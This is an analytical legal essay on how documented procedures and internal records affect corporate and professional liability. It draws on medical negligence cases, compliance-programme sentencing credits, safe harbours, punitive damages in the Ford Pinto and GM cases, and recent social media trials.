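A company that follows custom can rely partly on other companies' experience, so it needs less analysis of its own. Alder's cell had passed the standard safety tests, which is decent evidence of reasonable care, and some statutes make compliance with a recognised standard a formal defence. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the cyclist could still argue that the standard tests were inadequate. The cyclist's argument would be stronger if one competitor already ran six months of ageing tests. Alder could reply that the competitor's tests cost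 too much for the few defects they caught. In young industries, including AI development, there may be little custom for either side to cite.

### Professional opinion in English medical cases

English courts give professional custom much more weight when the defendant is a doctor. The rule comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

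Under both the *Bolam* test and the business judgment rule, judges defer on subjects they may not understand. Directors get this deference by informing themselves, but *Bolam* protects a doctor whose conduct other responsible doctors would support, however little thought the doctor gave it. It does not protect a conscientious doctor who reads widely and then invents a treatment that no responsible colleague would accept.

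The House of Lords, then the highest British court, set a limit on this deference in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho suffered catastrophic brain damage at a London hospital in 1984 after respiratory failure stopped his heart. Nurses had called a senior doctor when he had trouble breathing earlier that day, but she did not come. Putting a tube into his windpipe would probably have saved him.

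The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come. That breach caused the injury only if a doctor who came would have inserted the tube, or should have. The trial judge believed the senior doctor's testimony that she would not have inserted it, so the case depended on whether that choice would have been negligent. The experts disagreed. One of them, Dr Dinwiddie, thought the small risk of complete respiratory failure did not justify such an invasive procedure. According to Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence*, the Lords accepted the trial judge's decision that this view was not illogical, and Patrick's family lost. Nobody had weighed the options at his bedside, but the hospital escaped liability because leaving him without a tube would have been acceptable.

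The Lords added that expert support is not enough by itself. The experts' opinion must have a logical basis, and where a decision involves balancing risks against benefits, the judge should check that the experts have balanced them and reached a defensible conclusion. This is a kind of process review of the expert witnesses' reasoning, not the doctor's.

Judges rarely reject expert opinion on this ground, but the trial judge did in *Marriott* (1998). A general practitioner had examined a patient at home after a head injury and not sent him back to hospital. The examination could not rule out a blood clot, and the hospital had the equipment to find one. According to CMS's *Expert witness*, the Court of Appeal held that the judge could reject expert evidence that did not stand up to a comparison of risks and benefits. Hand would probably have reached the same result, because a trip to hospital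 was a small burden compared with the chance of a fatal or disabling injury.

The same limit applies to other professions. In *Edward Wong Finance* (1983), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council in London, a lender's solicitors had handed the purchase money for a property to the seller's solicitor in return for a promise to send the documents later. The seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. Nearly every solicitor in Hong Kong completed sales this way, but the Privy Council still found the practice negligent because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid. Its reasoning is close to Hand's in *The T.J. Hooper*.

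### Informed consent

Doctors also have to tell patients about risks, and since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), English and Scottish judges no longer leave the standard for doing so to the profession. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in 1999 to a son with serious disabilities after complications during delivery. The risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis had been 9 to 10 percent. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Informed consent*, her doctor did not routinely mention this risk to diabetic women because she considered the chance of a grave problem for the baby very small and thought that women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean.

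Under *Bolam*, the hospital could have defended this policy by showing that responsible doctors shared it. The Supreme Court held instead that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows of any material risk in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The doctor's reason for not mentioning the risk counted against her, because a risk that would change most women's decisions is clearly one they would think significant.

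A doctor's duty is to have a real conversation with the patient, and a signed form cannot replace it. *Landmark case makes it clear that informed consent is firmly part of English and Scots law*, from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, quotes the relevant passage, which says that the information must be comprehensible. A doctor therefore does not meet the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail, "let alone by routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". If judges follow this closely, a hospital that has a signed form for every patient but holds no real discussions would lose, while one with good discussions and poor forms could win if it could prove what its doctors had told their patients.

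Reasonable care can be difficult to prove, but gaps in the notes do not always defeat a defence. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, had visited a patient who died of a heart condition four days later. She accepted that her short note of the visit left out some of their discussion. The judges still relied on her account of asking him about chest pain, breathlessness and other symptoms. A Delaware judge deciding a motion to dismiss might have drawn an inference against her from the missing entries, but this case had already had a full hearing of the evidence.

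The family argued that Labinjoh should have told the patient about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had thought them inappropriate because he was not in pain and the diagnosis was unclear. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of opinion supported her, and the court held that this support was enough. In an example from the court's press summary, a doctor identifies ten possible treatments and decides, with responsible professional support, that only four are reasonable. The doctor must explain those four and their risks but need not mention the other six.

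*McCulloch* returns some control to the profession, because a patient can choose only among the treatments that the doctor considers reasonable. The judges worried that a broader duty would overload patients with information and leave doctors unable to predict what a court would require. But they were describing a doctor who had considered a treatment and rejected it, so a doctor who had never thought of it might have more difficulty relying on the case.

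### How potential jurors treat a doctor's notes

A case involving a Virginia doctor named Merenstein gives American doctors particular reason to wonder how much their notes protect them. In 1999 he explained to a 53-year-old man the advantages and drawbacks of the PSA blood test, which screens for prostate cancer. The test misses some cancers and finds others that would never have caused harm, and national guidelines recommended discussing it with patients. The man declined the test, and Merenstein recorded the conversation. A few years later another doctor ordered the test without discussing it, and the result led to a cancer diagnosis.

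At trial the man denied that Merenstein had properly explained the choice. Two doctors testified that standard practice in Virginia was simply to do the test. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his training programme liable. The verdict shows that a standard based on local custom can penalise a careful, documented conversation that other doctors skip. Many doctors expected the verdict to discourage such conversations, according to *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer*.

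Barry, Wescott and colleagues (2008), in *Reactions of Potential Jurors to a Hypothetical Malpractice Suit*, tested whether other jurors would have agreed. They divided 47 members of the public into six focus groups and gave them versions of the Merenstein case. The results appear in a review of research on patient involvement and lawsuits by Durand, Moulton and colleagues (2015), *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?*

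Three groups considered a doctor whose notes did not mention any discussion of the test, and 83 percent of these participants thought he had fallen below the standard of care. One explained, "Not documented, not done." When the notes recorded the discussion and the patient's refusal, 72 percent thought the doctor had met the standard. The researchers then showed all participants a video explaining the test and asked them to imagine that the patient had watched it before deciding and that the doctor had recorded this. The share who thought the doctor had met the standard rose to 94 percent.

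Results differed greatly between the missing note and the written one, but some participants had probably already discussed the version with no note, which could have made the written one look better by contrast. Durand and colleagues say the version with the written note went to the other three groups, yet they also attribute the 72 percent to "all participants". If all 47 voted, the percentages for that version all match whole numbers of people: 34 for the 72 percent, 13 for the 28 percent who thought the doctor had fallen short, and 11 for the 23 percent who thought he had caused harm.

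The video has a similar problem. Participants watched it themselves and learned why a sensible man might refuse the test, so some may have changed their minds about the refusal rather than the doctor's paperwork. A video also informs the patient better than a quick chat does, so this part of the experiment did not isolate the effect of a better record.

Durand and colleagues rated the study's quality as low. Its participants heard no medical experts, although expert evidence had mattered a great deal in the real trial. Chao, Robertson and Yokum warn lawyers that even 50 people in focus groups are too few to predict precisely what jurors will do. But *A Decision Aid May Offer Liability Protection for a Bad Obstetrical Outcome* (2018) reached a similar conclusion from mock trials about a birth that went badly after an earlier caesarean. Together, the studies make it likely that a written record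 helps a doctor persuade jurors, but they give little idea of how much.

Involving patients in decisions may also affect whether they complain. Birkeland, Bismark and colleagues (2021), in *Does greater patient involvement in healthcare decision-making affect malpractice complaints?*, randomly assigned 6,756 Danish men to one of 30 stories about the PSA test. The men rated how likely they would be to complain, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). When the doctor skipped the test without consulting the patient, the average rating was 1.76 if the patient had no cancer and 2.52 if he had untreatable cancer. It was 2.19 if he had untreatable cancer but had decided against the test together with the doctor. Sharing the decision thus removed a bit less than half of the increase that came with the bad outcome.

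## Defences that reward having a procedure

In a negligence case, a careful procedure is only evidence that the defendant behaved reasonably. In several other areas of law, procedure has a formal role as the duty itself, a complete defence or grounds for a smaller fine. The difficulty in all of them is that by the time a defendant points to the procedure, the harm it should have prevented has usually happened.

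### Pension trustees

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires people who run company pension plans in the United States to act with the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the field. Courts look at how the trustees made an investment, not how it performed. A trustee who compares several bond funds, checks their fees and takes advice before picking one has not broken this duty, even if the fund then loses 30 percent of its value.

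ERISA sets a stricter standard for trustees than Delaware law sets for directors. Ordinary carelessness is a breach, even if the trustee meant well. The statute also voids any clause that would excuse trustees from liability, so they can't get the exculpation that protects directors. A file showing what they investigated is therefore more useful to trustees than to directors.

Trustees who investigated nothing can still avoid paying if a prudent trustee would have made the same choice. *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* depended on this question. RJR Nabisco split its tobacco and food businesses in 1999, which left the tobacco company's retirement plan holding Nabisco shares. At a short meeting, a group of employees decided without research that the plan should sell the shares about six months after the split. The plan sold at a low price, and the shares then rose sharply after a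 takeover bid.

The trial judge found that this was a breach but ruled for the company because a prudent trustee *could* have sold. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the company had to prove that a prudent trustee more likely than not *would* have sold. If only three prudent trustees in ten would have sold, the company would meet the trial judge's test but not the appeals court's. Other appeals courts have put the burden of proof on the employees. The trial judge then found that a prudent trustee would have sold, given the risk of holding a single company's shares, and the same appeals court agreed in 2017.

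So the company won despite a poor process, much as the hospital did in *Bolitho*. A trustee with a good process never faces this second question, which requires a judge to assess the investment itself.

### Harassment by supervisors

US employers are normally liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee, even if nobody more senior knew. In June 1998 the Supreme Court gave them a defence in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. The defence is not available if the harassment led to dismissal, demotion or a similar official act.

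Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city under two supervisors who harassed her. The city had a written policy against harassment but had not circulated it to the beach staff, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a supervisor when complaining. The Court held that the city could not show reasonable care. Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman, knew about her employer's policy but did not use it. The Court sent her case back so that the employer could try to prove the defence.

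The procedure must therefore be one that employees know about and can use, but it need not have stopped the harassment. Under the wording of the second requirement, an employer loses the defence if the employee complains at once, even if it responds well, because the employee has used the procedure. An employee's silence usually helps the employer, because courts seldom accept a general fear of retaliation as a good excuse for not complaining. A procedure that employees distrust can protect an employer better than one they use, particularly if judges take a written policy as proof of care, as sociologists have found they often do.

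### Failure to prevent crime

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if somebody acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew. The company can defend itself by proving that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery.

The defence only becomes relevant after a bribe, so Parliament must have meant that adequate procedures can sometimes fail to prevent one. Government guidance describes what the procedures should include, such as an assessment of the company's risks, checks on its business partners and commitment from its senior managers.

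In 2018 a jury considered the defence in the case of Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees. Its managing director had bribed a client's project manager to win contracts. A new chief executive discovered the payments, and the firm reported them to the police. Skansen argued that a small local business did not need elaborate rules, and pointed to its general policies on honesty and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts. The jury rejected the defence and convicted the firm. Because juries do not give reasons, other small firms could not tell from the verdict what would have been enough.

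Parliament extended the approach to tax evasion in 2017 and to fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The government gave companies until 1 September 2025 to prepare for the fraud offence. It covers only large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of these criteria: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. A company has a defence if its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 saw no real difference between "adequate" and "reasonable" procedures. Under either standard, the company has to persuade a jury that already knows about the crime, so hindsight may affect how the jury judges the procedures here too.

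### How a compliance programme reduces a US fine

American federal law offers companies no general defence of this kind. A company is usually guilty of crimes that its employees commit on its behalf, whatever procedures it had, but those procedures can reduce its fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets out the calculation, which judges must consider but need not follow.

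The judge first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three figures: the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and an amount from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. Next the judge works out a *culpability score*, which starts at 5 points and falls by 3 if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme. The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the judge multiplies the base fine by each to get the recommended range of fines.

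Suppose a junior salesperson at Alder, which has 300 employees, forges laboratory certificates to win orders. Alder has since compensated its customers, and the base fine is $10 million. A score of 5 has multipliers of 1.0 and 2.0, so the range is $10 million to $20 million. With an effective programme the score is 2, the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, and the range is $4 million to $8 million. What Alder does about the crime also changes the score:

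| Alder's response | Score and range without an effective programme | Score and range with one |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the forgery from investigators and does nothing to help | 5: $10 million to $20 million | 2: $4 million to $8 million |
| Learns of it from investigators, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility | 3: $6 million to $12 million | 0: $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Finds it first, reports it promptly, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility | 0: $0.5 million to $2 million | −3: $0.5 million to $2 million |

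The programme does not change the range in the last row because the multipliers stop falling at a score of 0, although a judge choosing a fine within that range can take the lower score into account. A programme is still valuable to a company in that position because it may be how the company found the forgery before anyone else.

If a sales manager had forged the certificates, Alder's score would rise by 2, and the judge would presume that the programme was ineffective unless Alder proved otherwise. If Alder could not, and did nothing to help investigators, its range would be $14 million to $28 million. If a senior executive took part, Alder would normally lose the credit. To keep it, Alder would have to show that the person running the programme reported directly to the board, that the programme caught the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, that the company promptly told the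 authorities, and that nobody running the programme was involved. A company of any size also loses the credit if it learns of a crime and unreasonably delays reporting it.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the amounts in the base-fine table for inflation, effective November 1, 2026. The top amount rises from $150 million to $200 million. The older amounts still apply to crimes committed before that date.

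To earn the credit, a programme must be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". Missing one crime does not necessarily disqualify it, but a second crime of the same kind raises doubts. A written code meets only a small part of the requirements. The directors must know how the programme operates, and the person who runs it needs adequate resources and access to the board. The company must also audit its own conduct, discipline offenders and let employees report crimes without fear of retaliation. A small company can do much of this informally, for example by training people at staff meetings and having managers walk around the workplace.

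### How often judges give the credit

Judges have almost never given organisations the credit for an effective compliance programme. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in federal courts between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received it. About half of the 4,946 could not have received it, because the fine rules exclude some kinds of crime, including environmental ones, and judges can skip the calculation for organisations too poor to pay. Among the 2,421 to which judges applied the rules, the rate was still only about 1 in 220. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows little change in fiscal year 2025, when one organisation out of 36 had an effective programme.

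One reason is that most of these organisations had no programme to assess. Grilli and colleagues found that 89.6 percent had no programme at all and that 70.4 percent had fewer than 50 employees. Another is that people with authority had in many cases taken part in the crime or tolerated it, which often rules out the credit or makes it harder to get. Of the organisations that went through the fine calculation, 58.3 percent received extra points for this.

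Of the 11 successful organisations, seven had received those extra points themselves, and none had reported its crime to the authorities. Six had fewer than 50 employees, so a large compliance department wasn't essential. The court papers did not describe the 11 programmes in enough detail to show what made them effective.

Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution. The figures are consistent with this but cannot establish it without a comparison group, because small firms that never commit a crime often have no programme either. Since 1999, prosecutors have also considered a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it, so companies with the best programmes may never reach sentencing and may therefore be missing from the figures. The count shows that courts almost never give the discount at sentencing, but a good programme could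 still help a company a great deal earlier in the case.

### How prosecutors look for paper programmes

Prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division have a guide to assessing these programmes, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). The department first published it in 2017 and updated it in September 2024 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024). The guide is built around three questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", with enough resources and authority for it to function, and whether it works in practice.

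A company can answer much of the first question with documents. The other two are harder to answer that way, because prosecutors look at budgets, staffing and past decisions. They ask, for instance, whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, whether the company tracks which policies its employees look up, and what it changed after earlier misconduct. Cedar's lawyer could write an excellent code of conduct in a weekend but would struggle to produce records of compliance staff blocking profitable deals.

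The 2024 update added questions about new technology. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, prosecutors now ask how a company governs its use of AI, both in its business and in its compliance programme, and how it limits unintended consequences.

This is a better test than reading the manual, but it has weaknesses. Prosecutors have wide discretion, so they can still prosecute a company that gives a good answer. Some of the evidence is also easy to manufacture. A company can report that every employee completed an online course without showing that any of them learned anything.

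The department has since tied larger rewards to actions that are harder to fake. In March 2026 it issued its first department-wide policy on corporate crime. The main promise, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, is that prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Some companies that don't qualify can still get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the recommended fine range, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. If Alder's range were $6 million to $12 million, the discount would reduce its fine to between $1.5 million and $3 million.

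A company can only report misconduct that it knows about, so this policy gives it a reason to want a programme that detects it. A programme that existed only on paper would not have caught the forged certificates.

### Cybersecurity safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 protects businesses from some lawsuits after hackers steal personal data. It is a *safe harbour*, a rule that shields a party from liability if it followed a stated procedure or standard. The business must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme, and that the programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. How extensive the programme must be depends on factors such as the business's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

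A business that proves this has a complete defence to claims, such as negligence, that poor security caused the breach. It does not have to show that its programme would stop most attacks. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract, and the statute does not make a business negligent merely for having no programme.

Ordinary negligence law would let a customer argue that the framework itself was inadequate, as Hand found the tug companies' practice to be in *The T.J. Hooper*. Ohio gives up that check for predictability, so a business knows in advance what it has to do and a judge doesn't have to decide which precautions were worth their cost. But customers bear the loss when a framework hasn't kept up with hackers' methods.

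A business must comply with its programme, so buying a manual is not enough to qualify for the safe harbour. Suppose Birch's programme says that staff will install security updates within 30 days, and hackers get in through a flaw for which an update had been available for six months. Birch would have trouble proving that it followed its own rules. This would be easier if it had promised to install updates within a year, so the safe harbour gives businesses a reason to promise less. The framework limits how little they can promise, but the words "reasonably conform" leave them some room.

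Other states have adopted narrower versions, and some proposals for AI safe harbours use a similar design. Utah's 2021 statute denies the defence to a business that knew of a specific threat and did not act on it within a reasonable time. Connecticut's 2021 statute protects a business only from punitive damages, so customers can still recover their actual losses.

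## When written records increase liability

The engineers' memo in Alder's file would help its directors if shareholders sued, because it shows that they informed themselves before they voted. But if a cyclist burned by the battery sued, the same memo would show that the company knew about the danger and sold the battery anyway.

A company that thinks carefully about a risk learns about it, so any honest record of its care also shows what it knew. Evidence of that knowledge hurts the company most when a jury is deciding whether to award punitive damages in addition to compensation.

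### Punitive damages and conscious disregard

Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, and ordinary carelessness doesn't justify them. In California, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than plaintiffs usually have to meet.

In a 1979 case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that a defendant can act with malice without wishing to hurt anyone, by acting with *conscious disregard* of the probable dangerous consequences. Unlike negligence, conscious disregard depends on what the defendant actually knew. If Birch had never run ageing tests or estimated the risk, the cyclist would struggle to prove that it consciously disregarded a danger, whereas Alder's memo makes that much easier to prove.

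The danger must be probable, not just possible, but this requirement helps manufacturers less than it might seem to. If each of Alder's 200,000 bicycles had a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching fire, an individual cyclist would face very little risk, but Alder should expect about two fires. If an engineer wrote down that calculation, the cyclist's lawyer would have a written forecast of the number of victims.

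### Grimshaw v. Ford

The best-known American case about such records began in May 1972, when a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 miles an hour, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his entire body.

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes how Ford designed the Pinto, reading the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour as appeal courts must after a verdict. Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. It settled the styling before much of the engineering, so the fuel tank had to go behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests at 21 miles an hour, the tank was punctured and leaked. A set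 of changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision like the one in the case.

Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top managers knew about the weakness and the cheap repairs when they approved the car. The plaintiffs also had a planning report, Exhibit 125, which senior managers discussed in April 1971, before the 1972 model went on sale. It put the cost of a protective "flak suit" or a bladder for the tank at $4 to $8 a car. The report recommended delaying installation across Ford's cars from 1974 to 1976, which would save $20.9 million.

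The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure. The judge had told the jurors that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car, so the verdict doesn't mean every compromise on safety is malicious. But the appeal court counted Ford's method of reasoning against it, criticising a "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

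### The memo that the jurors did not see

The document most people associate with the Pinto is a different one, often called the Grush-Saunby report after the Ford employees who wrote it. It compared the costs and benefits of a change to reduce fuel leaks. The figures appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 180 deaths × $200,000, plus 180 serious burns × $67,000, plus 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 | About $49.5 million |
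| Costs | 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 | About $137.5 million |

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford waited eight years to make the Pinto safer because its internal cost-benefit analysis showed that acting sooner would not be profitable. However, the analysis covered fuel leaks in rollovers, while the Pinto's notorious problem was rear-end collisions. According to WardsAuto, which summarises research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, the analysis was written for federal regulators and covered American vehicles in general. It put a dollar value on life because the regulators did, and it did not compare the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits.

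*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) says that the plaintiffs used this analysis in court to portray Ford as callous. But according to the appeal court, the trial judge excluded the report. The jurors did hear Copp testify that Ford weighed lives against savings, so they knew about the practice without seeing its most famous example. The crash tests, Copp's testimony and Exhibit 125 better explain the verdict, because they showed that managers knew about a specific defect and put off a cheap repair.

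General Motors had a similar memo, which did come up in court. In it, a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, valued each death at $200,000 and concluded in 1973 that preventing fuel fires in all accidents would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror said of the company, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The trial judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

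GM's calculation was wrong, although the verdict seems to punish the company for having made one at all. Ivey based the value of a life roughly on what courts award bereaved families. That figure mostly reflects lost income and leaves out how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. Viscusi redid the calculation with $7 million per life, a typical estimate from economic research at the time of the trial, and found that the safer design was worth about $77 a car. It would have cost $8.59 a car, so GM should have adopted it. Ford's rollover calculation had the same weakness, since the change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death.

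### Viscusi's experiment

These cases can't show whether jurors would also punish a company for a sound analysis, so Viscusi tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) with 489 mock jurors, all eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about deaths caused by a vehicle's electrical system. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. Families had already received $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award them and how much.

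A sequel with 206 people, which Viscusi (2002) reported, varied how the company had used the analysis and how it explained it:

| What participants read about the company | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| It did an analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
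| It did an analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the figure federal regulators used | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: a staff engineer did an analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: it explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The third company compared a burden of $40 million with an expected loss of 10 × $3 million, or $30 million. Under the Hand formula, those figures meant that leaving out the safer design was not negligent. The median award against it was still ten times the median against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspected that jurors took the $3 million figure as a starting point and thought they had to go above it to make the company care more about safety.

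The participants may have been partly right to blame the company. Viscusi later used a value of $7 million a life for the Malibu case. At that value, the safer design would have been worth $70 million, and the company should have adopted it. That could justify finding the company negligent, but it doesn't explain why a company that tried to value lives should pay more than one that never considered their value.

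The experiment was a survey, so participants did not sit through a trial. They also learned that the company had later fixed the design, information a real judge would often keep from a jury. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result should not surprise anyone after the outcry over the Pinto. That is a fair point about the finding's novelty, but it also supports the finding. The last row of the table is more encouraging for companies, since a good explanation removed most of the penalty. It also matters whether a judge or a jury decides the case. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did.

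In the study by Barry and colleagues, by contrast, written notes that the patient had chosen to take the risk helped the doctor. Jurors may react so differently to a car company's analysis because it records that somebody else chose the risk for the driver.

### How companies avoid creating evidence

Companies can respond by changing what their employees write. A General Motors memo told staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports and presentations. The examples included "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "serious". Another memo discouraged people test-driving company vehicles from writing comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen".

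Viscusi argues that earlier verdicts probably taught GM to behave this way, but accepts that nobody has established the connection. GM's 315-page report on its faulty ignition switches mentioned no economic study of safety. GM officials had classified the fault as a matter of "convenience". In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but did not recall the cars until 2014. Using GM's count of 13 deaths and the government's later value of $9.1 million a life, Viscusi calculated that preventing those deaths was worth $118 million. This calculation uses hindsight, because GM didn't know in 2007 how many people would die. But if engineers had been able to call the fault a safety defect, someone might have done a similar calculation in time.

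GM's directors still won dismissal of the shareholders' suit because of their minutes and committee papers. A company can therefore benefit from keeping thorough records in the boardroom and vague ones in engineering, although its directors then learn less about what the engineers think.

Employees can also decide things orally or in messages that soon disappear. For years, Google's internal chats deleted themselves after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. A company may usually delete routine messages, but once it expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. Three federal judges criticised Google for failing to do so:

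- In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chats out of a lawsuit brought by Epic Games over Google's app store. He told the jurors that they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic.
- In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. He was taken aback by its efforts to avoid a paper trail, which included training employees to avoid certain antitrust terms and to add lawyers to emails that weren't really requests for legal advice. He did not penalise Google for this but warned that it "may not be so lucky in the next one".
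- In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology, wrote that its deletions and misuse of legal privilege "may well be sanctionable". She did not need to decide, because the surviving evidence had already proved the case.

Google lost all three cases despite deleting chats, but the deletion may still have helped it, since nobody can know what the chats contained or how much worse the judgments would have been with them. Federal courts can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that keeps no chats from the start, or makes all its decisions in unrecorded conversations, is much less likely to face that instruction.

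Another response is to stop asking questions whose answers might be embarrassing. This is harder to detect than deletion, because a study that nobody commissioned leaves no records.

### Internal research in the social media trials

Two verdicts in March 2026 gave companies a new reason to worry about their own research. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as KGM accused Meta and Google's YouTube of harming her mental health. Her family alleged that the companies had deliberately made their platforms addictive despite internal research showing possible harm, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California jury finds Meta, Google liable for teen’s mental distress* (2026). The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as Mealey's reported in *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M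 In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026).

The jurors in Los Angeles saw internal messages as well as formal studies. In one message, an employee described Instagram as "like a drug" and the company as "basically pushers", according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict*. The firm represented KGM, so it had a strong incentive to quote the most damaging lines. Readers can't tell from the size of the verdict how much the research mattered compared with remarks like these or with the medical evidence.

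In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta would present its arguments in later filings.

Ignorance of an obvious risk is no defence to negligence, so a company that responds to these cases by not studying teenagers could still be liable. It would also lose the chance to fix the problem before anybody sued. Research adds most to a company's liability when the company learns about a harm and neither reduces it nor warns people. AI developers face the same choice with internal evaluations of their models.

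### What the law protects

*Attorney-client privilege* lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If Alder's engineers email a lawyer to ask whether a 2 percent risk requires a warning, Alder can normally withhold the email, but the cyclist's lawyer can still ask the engineers under oath what they thought the risk was. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering discussion does not make it privileged. A related rule protects documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit, but it seldom covers routine safety work.

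Privilege can also hurt a company, because a company generally can't show a judge the helpful parts of its lawyers' advice and withhold the rest. A board that sends all its safety discussions through lawyers may have to give up the privilege to prove that it was careful. In Delaware, shareholders with good cause can sometimes obtain privileged documents, as they did from Walmart in 2014.

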